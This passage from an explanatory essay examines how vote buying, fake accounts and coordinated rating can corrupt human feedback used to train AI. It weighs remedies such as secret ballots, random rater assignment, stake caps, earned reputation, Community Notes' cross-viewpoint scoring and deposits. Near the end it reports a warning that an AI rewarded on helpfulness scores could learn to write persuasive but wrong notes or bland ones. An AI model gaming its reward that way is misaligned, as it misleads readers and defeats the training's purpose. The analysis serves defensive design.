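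A bigger weakness is that Olga can sell the key itself. In the original plan, each voter puts down a deposit that anyone with her key can take, so selling the key means trusting the buyer with the deposit. The deposit doesn't help if the buyer keeps the key inside hardware that provably can't take the money, like the chips a Dark DAO would use. A buyer can also create the key and have Olga register it as her own, an attack that *A vote-buying attack prevention tactic in MACI* tries to block with a period for changing keys before voting starts.

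According to ctrlc03, MACI now processes messages in reverse order, so key changes are "not really 'implemented'", although a voter can still cancel earlier votes with a final message. *State of Private Voting 2026*, from PSE, the group that develops MACI, still credits key changes with protecting voters from bribery. If Olga and a buyer both have her key, each can try to send the last message. To discourage people from selling their keys, the design proposal suggests tying each key to a passport check, so that anyone who sells one also loses access to all future votes.

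A buyer can also pay voters based on the outcome, without checking how anyone voted. If Olga has a one-in-ten chance of deciding the result, a promise of $100 to every voter if B wins makes voting for B worth an extra $10 to her. *MACI and group bribe attacks* proposes adding secret voters whose votes don't count. With nine secret voters for every real one, the buyer would have to make the promise to ten times as many people. A trainer could get the same effect by secretly discarding most ratings, but would still have to pay for the discarded ones.

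MACI has had only modest use. PSE reports that MACI supported three community funding rounds, which distributed nearly $30,000 in total. In another round, one participant's invalid key prevented the coordinator from producing the proof, so the round couldn't be completed. The developers archived MACI's code repository on August 19, 2026, according to *Proof boundaries in a minimal homomorphic tally for token weighted voting*.

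Secret ballots also don't stop someone from buying votes by renting tokens, because the buyer casts those votes directly. Secrecy would also hide the public evidence that researchers used to find vote sales on Steemit.

### Random assignment

If the trainer chooses the raters for each comparison at random, most of a buyer's accounts never see the one the buyer cares about.

Suppose a pool has 2,000 members, 70 percent of honest members prefer answer A, and the trainer draws 20 people for each comparison. The buyer still needs to control 28.6 percent of the votes for an even split, but now has to bribe that share of the whole pool, about 570 people, instead of six of the 20. The table uses the same prices as before.

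| Method | The buyer knows the 20 raters, or anyone can vote | The trainer draws 20 from 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bribes of $5 | 6 people, $30 | 570 people, $2,850 |
| Bribes of $1,000 | 6 people, $6,000 | 570 people, $570,000 |
| Fake accounts at $0.26 | 9 accounts, $2.34 | About 800 accounts, $208 |

The cost of buying ratings rises roughly a hundredfold because the pool is a hundred times as large as the sample. Fake accounts are still cheap, so the trainer also needs to check identities.

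A buyer with less money can hope for a lucky draw. Bribing 200 of the 2,000 members raises the chance that B wins an outright majority from about 2 to 8 percent. The hundredfold increase also applies only to a buyer who cares about one comparison. If each bribe covers all of a rater's work, the same 570 people can influence every comparison that mentions the buyer's shoes.

The buyer could avoid most of the cost by offering $5 to anyone who receives a comparison that includes its brand and votes for the brand. It would then pay only people the trainer had selected. But all 2,000 members would have to hear about the offer, any of them could report it, and the buyer would need proof of each vote. Random assignment works much better if raters can't provide that proof.

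The protection also weakens when honest members ignore their assignments. If a tenth of the pool is bribed and always responds, while only half of the honest members do, the bribed members cast 18 percent of the votes. Specialist questions reduce the protection further. If only 100 members can judge a medical answer, drawing 20 of them raises the buyer's cost just fivefold.

### Caps and longer locks

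Lui and Sun propose capping each Bittensor wallet's stake at the 88th percentile, so that any larger stake counts only as much as the one at that percentile. Applied to past records, the cap raised the median share of wallets needed to control 51 percent of the stake from 1 or 2 percent to about 20 percent. Gentler rules, such as counting the logarithm of each stake, only doubled or tripled that share.

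Those records date from when nobody could gain voting weight by splitting a large stake. Suppose 88 wallets hold 10 tokens each and another 12 hold 1,000 each. The cap is 10 tokens, so every wallet has the same weight, and the owner of a 1,000-token wallet has 1 percent of the total weight. If that owner splits the 1,000 tokens evenly among 100 wallets and nobody else splits theirs, the cap stays at 10. The owner's wallets now have a combined weight of 1,000, and everyone else's have 990.

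Someone with less than 8 percent of the tokens would then have a majority of the votes, whereas without the cap they would have had less than 8 percent. A per-wallet cap can therefore make a takeover cheaper, unless the other large holders also split their stakes or the network limits how many wallets can take part.

*DAO Discussion* proposes a limit on how many votes each account can give one candidate, with any votes above the limit going to the voter's other choices. This proposal has the same weakness. With a limit of 10 million, LobbyFi's buyer could have given Schiarizzi only 10 million of the 19.3 million rented votes, but two accounts with fewer than 10 million votes each could have given Schiarizzi all of them.

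Splitting tokens among accounts doesn't get around longer locks if a token locked for a year has the same weight in any account. Locks mainly stop people who borrow tokens for a short time. At 5 percent annual interest, borrowing $200,000 of tokens costs about $190 for a week but $40,000 for four years. A long lock also exposes a buyer to any fall in the token's price that the attack causes.

People with locked tokens can still rent out their votes, as they do on Curve. The participants who proposed Arbitrum's cap also considered requiring voters to lock tokens before an election, but decided people could easily get around it. They thought 5 ETH per election might be enough to persuade people to lock tokens just to sell the votes. Long locks also shut out knowledgeable raters who can't tie up their savings.

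### Reputation earned on checked work

A trainer could instead give more weight to raters whose past judgments were accurate. To measure accuracy, experts would review a random sample of comparisons after the raters had finished. Unlike known-answer questions, these would be ordinary comparisons, so raters couldn't recognize them in advance.

The best weight for a rater is the logarithm of their odds of being right, but a short record can make that number far too large. One solution is to start everyone with ten imaginary checks, five right and five wrong:

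weight = log( (right + 5) / (wrong + 5) ).

A new account has a weight of log(5/5), or 0, so opening many accounts gives a buyer no influence at first. A rater with 36 right answers and 4 wrong ones has a weight of log(41/9), or 1.52. If experts check a tenth of all comparisons, earning that record takes about 400 ratings. A buyer can still pay for those ratings or have a capable AI produce them.

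The greater danger is that someone behaves well until a vote matters. Suppose this rater now sells one vote. The experts have a 10 percent chance of checking it, and if they find it wrong, the rater's weight falls only to log(41/10), or 1.41, so the expected loss is about 0.01. A long good record gives a rater more influence to sell and reduces the expected loss from each dishonest vote. The trainer could give recent work more weight or check more comparisons that mention companies and products, but experts still couldn't easily tell a bribe from an honest mistake.

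Reputation is hard to sell only if the account that holds it is hard to sell. The trainer can forbid account transfers, but Idena's members showed that people can keep an account in their own name and let someone else run it.

Community Notes, a system on the social media site X, provides some evidence on earned privileges. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. Outside developers can also run AI programs that write notes. As Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe, each program gets a daily limit based largely on

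(helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes,

usually over the past 14 days. A score of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows 500. Such a short period means that a program whose work gets worse soon loses its privileges, though it can also regain them quickly.

These scores come from other users' ratings, so dishonest raters can influence them. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated 10,750 raters and a filter that removes people who often disagree with the final result. The filter worked well while dishonest raters were rare. When about 12 percent of raters were dishonest and consistently rated helpful notes as unhelpful, they shifted the result so far that the filter no longer removed them, and no helpful notes got through. Experts would give the trainer a standard that raters can't shift, but a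 buyer could try to bribe the experts.

### Agreement across opposing groups

Community Notes doesn't publish a note just because most raters like it. The note also needs support from people who usually disagree. Raters call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the system predicts each rating as

μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note).

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, i(rater) is how generous the rater is, and f(rater) and f(note) represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The system estimates all of these from the ratings, so nobody has to state their politics. The note's helpfulness score is i(note). It must reach 0.40, f(note) must be between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note must pass several other tests.

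Suppose two notes each have 16 raters, of whom 12 call the note helpful and 4 do not. Each rater has a viewpoint of 1 or −1, and μ plus each rater's generosity equals 0.3.

| | Helpful ratings from viewpoint 1 | Helpful ratings from viewpoint −1 | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 12 of 12 | 0 of 4 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
| Second note | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45 |

The score here is the average of the two groups' approval rates, minus 0.3. The first note fails although it has as many supporters as the second, and a hundred more from the same side wouldn't change its score. The actual system also lowers scores when there are few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that this is like adding about nine ratings of zero. A note with 10 ratings needs an average of about 0.76 after adjusting for raters and viewpoints, while one with 90 needs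 only 0.44.

This makes one-sided campaigns much less effective, but an attacker can fake agreement. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 old notes to give themselves a chosen viewpoint. The accounts' viewpoint scores ranged from about −0.4 to 0.4. An attacker could then have accounts with apparently opposing views support the same note.

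Selvam and colleagues report that fewer than ten added ratings could push up to 10.7 percent of notes with below-median scores over the threshold, assuming viewpoints anywhere from −1 to 1. For the range their accounts actually reached, the figure was 7 percent. The experiment covered only the main formula, not X's other protections.

They also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. Suppose everyone who liked a note has a viewpoint of −0.5. If someone at −1 dislikes it, the formula may estimate that support increases toward the center and predict even more support at 0. The helpfulness score is the predicted support at 0, after the adjustments for μ and generosity, so it goes up.

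Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note costs $30.50, which covers a month's phone service for ten accounts at $3 each and ten ratings at 5 cents each. This leaves out the 100 earlier ratings per account, which would add $50 at the same price per rating. The attacker could reuse the accounts, although X looks for groups that repeatedly vote together.

X has since added a form of random assignment. Anyone can still rate any note, but X also calculates a score using only ratings it has requested from contributors. If the two scores differ too much, the note isn't shown as helpful. With a 1 percent sample, the attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts, which would cost about $3,000. Four of the paper's authors work on Community Notes, and the paper doesn't report how well the new check has worked against real attacks.

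Raters can also manipulate the system by blocking notes. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a coordinated group of 5 to 20 percent of raters could keep targeted helpful notes from appearing. Even with honest raters, the formula rejected more than 40 percent of helpful notes in simulations of realistic size.

Requiring broad agreement is also slow. Laprevotte reports that only about 9 percent of notes on X are published, on average 26 hours after the post. Of 529,847 unpublished notes that failed only the helpfulness test, about a third would have passed with enough additional ratings like those they already had. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is stronger than that of several notes X published earlier. In a test on past data, this rule published notes a median of 0.9 hours sooner, but relying on fewer ratings could make support easier to fake.

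The main limitation for AI ratings is that Community Notes usually captures political disagreement. A running shoe company can bribe people on the left as easily as people on the right, and the formula would treat their ratings as genuine agreement. X could track more kinds of disagreement, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the formula might then pick up differences in taste in humor or writing style.

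### Training models on Community Notes

Ratings from Community Notes already help train AI models. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward model that predicts how different kinds of raters would judge a note, then combines the predictions into a helpfulness score. An AI trained on that score would learn to write notes that appeal to opposing groups. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes an earlier system, Supernotes, that used a similar simulated jury of raters to choose among AI-written notes.

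Miller and colleagues describe X's Community Writer, a system in daily use that uses a standard Grok model and another that its developers trained further on Community Notes data. In June 2026 it wrote 52 percent of the notes that X showed as helpful while using 22 percent of all ratings. The system also avoids unpromising posts and deletes notes that start badly, so these figures don't show how much the extra training helped.

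*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that raters across the political spectrum preferred AI-written notes to human-written ones. But Li and colleagues warn that an AI rewarded for helpfulness scores could learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, or bland ones that offend nobody. If bought ratings enter the training data, the AI could also learn to write the kind of note the buyer wanted.

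### A deposit without voting weight

A trainer could combine several of these remedies and use stake only as a deposit. Suppose the trainer wants ratings for 40,000 comparisons of science and coding answers. It recruits 2,000 people, checks their identities, and takes a $20 deposit from each. The deposit doesn't affect how much a person's ratings count.

The trainer randomly assigns 20 people to each comparison, so each person gives 400 ratings. Raters submit their ratings privately and receive no record they could show a buyer. Experts later check a random 4,000 comparisons, including about 40 that each rater judged. New raters start with equal weights, which the trainer adjusts using the reputation formula before it trains the reward model.

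A rater who gets fewer than 26 of 40 checks right loses the deposit. Someone who guesses has about a 96 percent chance of losing it, while someone who is right 85 percent of the time has about a one in 2,400 chance. Unlike slashing on UMA, this rule doesn't penalize raters for disagreeing with the majority. The trainer should give forfeited deposits to charity so that it has no reason to fail raters.

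At 50 cents each, 800,000 ratings cost $400,000. If each expert check costs $10, 4,000 checks add $40,000. For comparisons of poems, the trainer would weight all raters equally and take nothing from their deposits, since experts have no correct answer to check against.

The deposit does little to prevent bribery. A rater who expects to earn another $200 and sees a 5 percent chance of getting caught needs a bribe of at least $10. If getting caught also meant losing the $20 deposit, the minimum would rise by only $1. Bribing the roughly 570 people needed for an even split would then cost about $6,300. Most of the protection comes from random assignment, private ratings and the chance that someone reports the offer.

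The deposit is more useful against fake accounts. If the identity check failed completely, 800 fake accounts would need $16,000 in deposits, compared with $208 for phone verification. The attacker would lose most of the deposits if the accounts guessed their ratings. But if the attacker used an AI to rate everything accurately except the buyer's products, they would get the deposits back and also collect the pay.

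A $20 deposit could exclude people in poorer countries. It equals about 28 hours' pay at the median Indonesian wage used in the study of Idena. The trainer could instead hold back each rater's first $20 of earnings, but the attacker would then need less money to start.

The trainer's employees could alter the ratings, as in any recruited pool. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each batch would let an auditor detect later changes, but not a biased choice of questions or experts. Raters can still rent out their accounts, and a buyer can still offer to pay all the raters if the finished AI recommends the buyer's product.

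Some projects may have good reasons to keep stake weighting. It doesn't require identity checks, and token holders who pay to build a model may have a fair claim to decide what it should be good at, even if they're no better than others at judging its answers.

A project could also give stake a small share of the total weight, such as 20 percent, and divide the rest equally among verified people. Someone who owned all the tokens would have only slightly more than 20 percent of the weight. But an attacker who ran more than 62.5 percent of the verified accounts would have a majority without owning any tokens.
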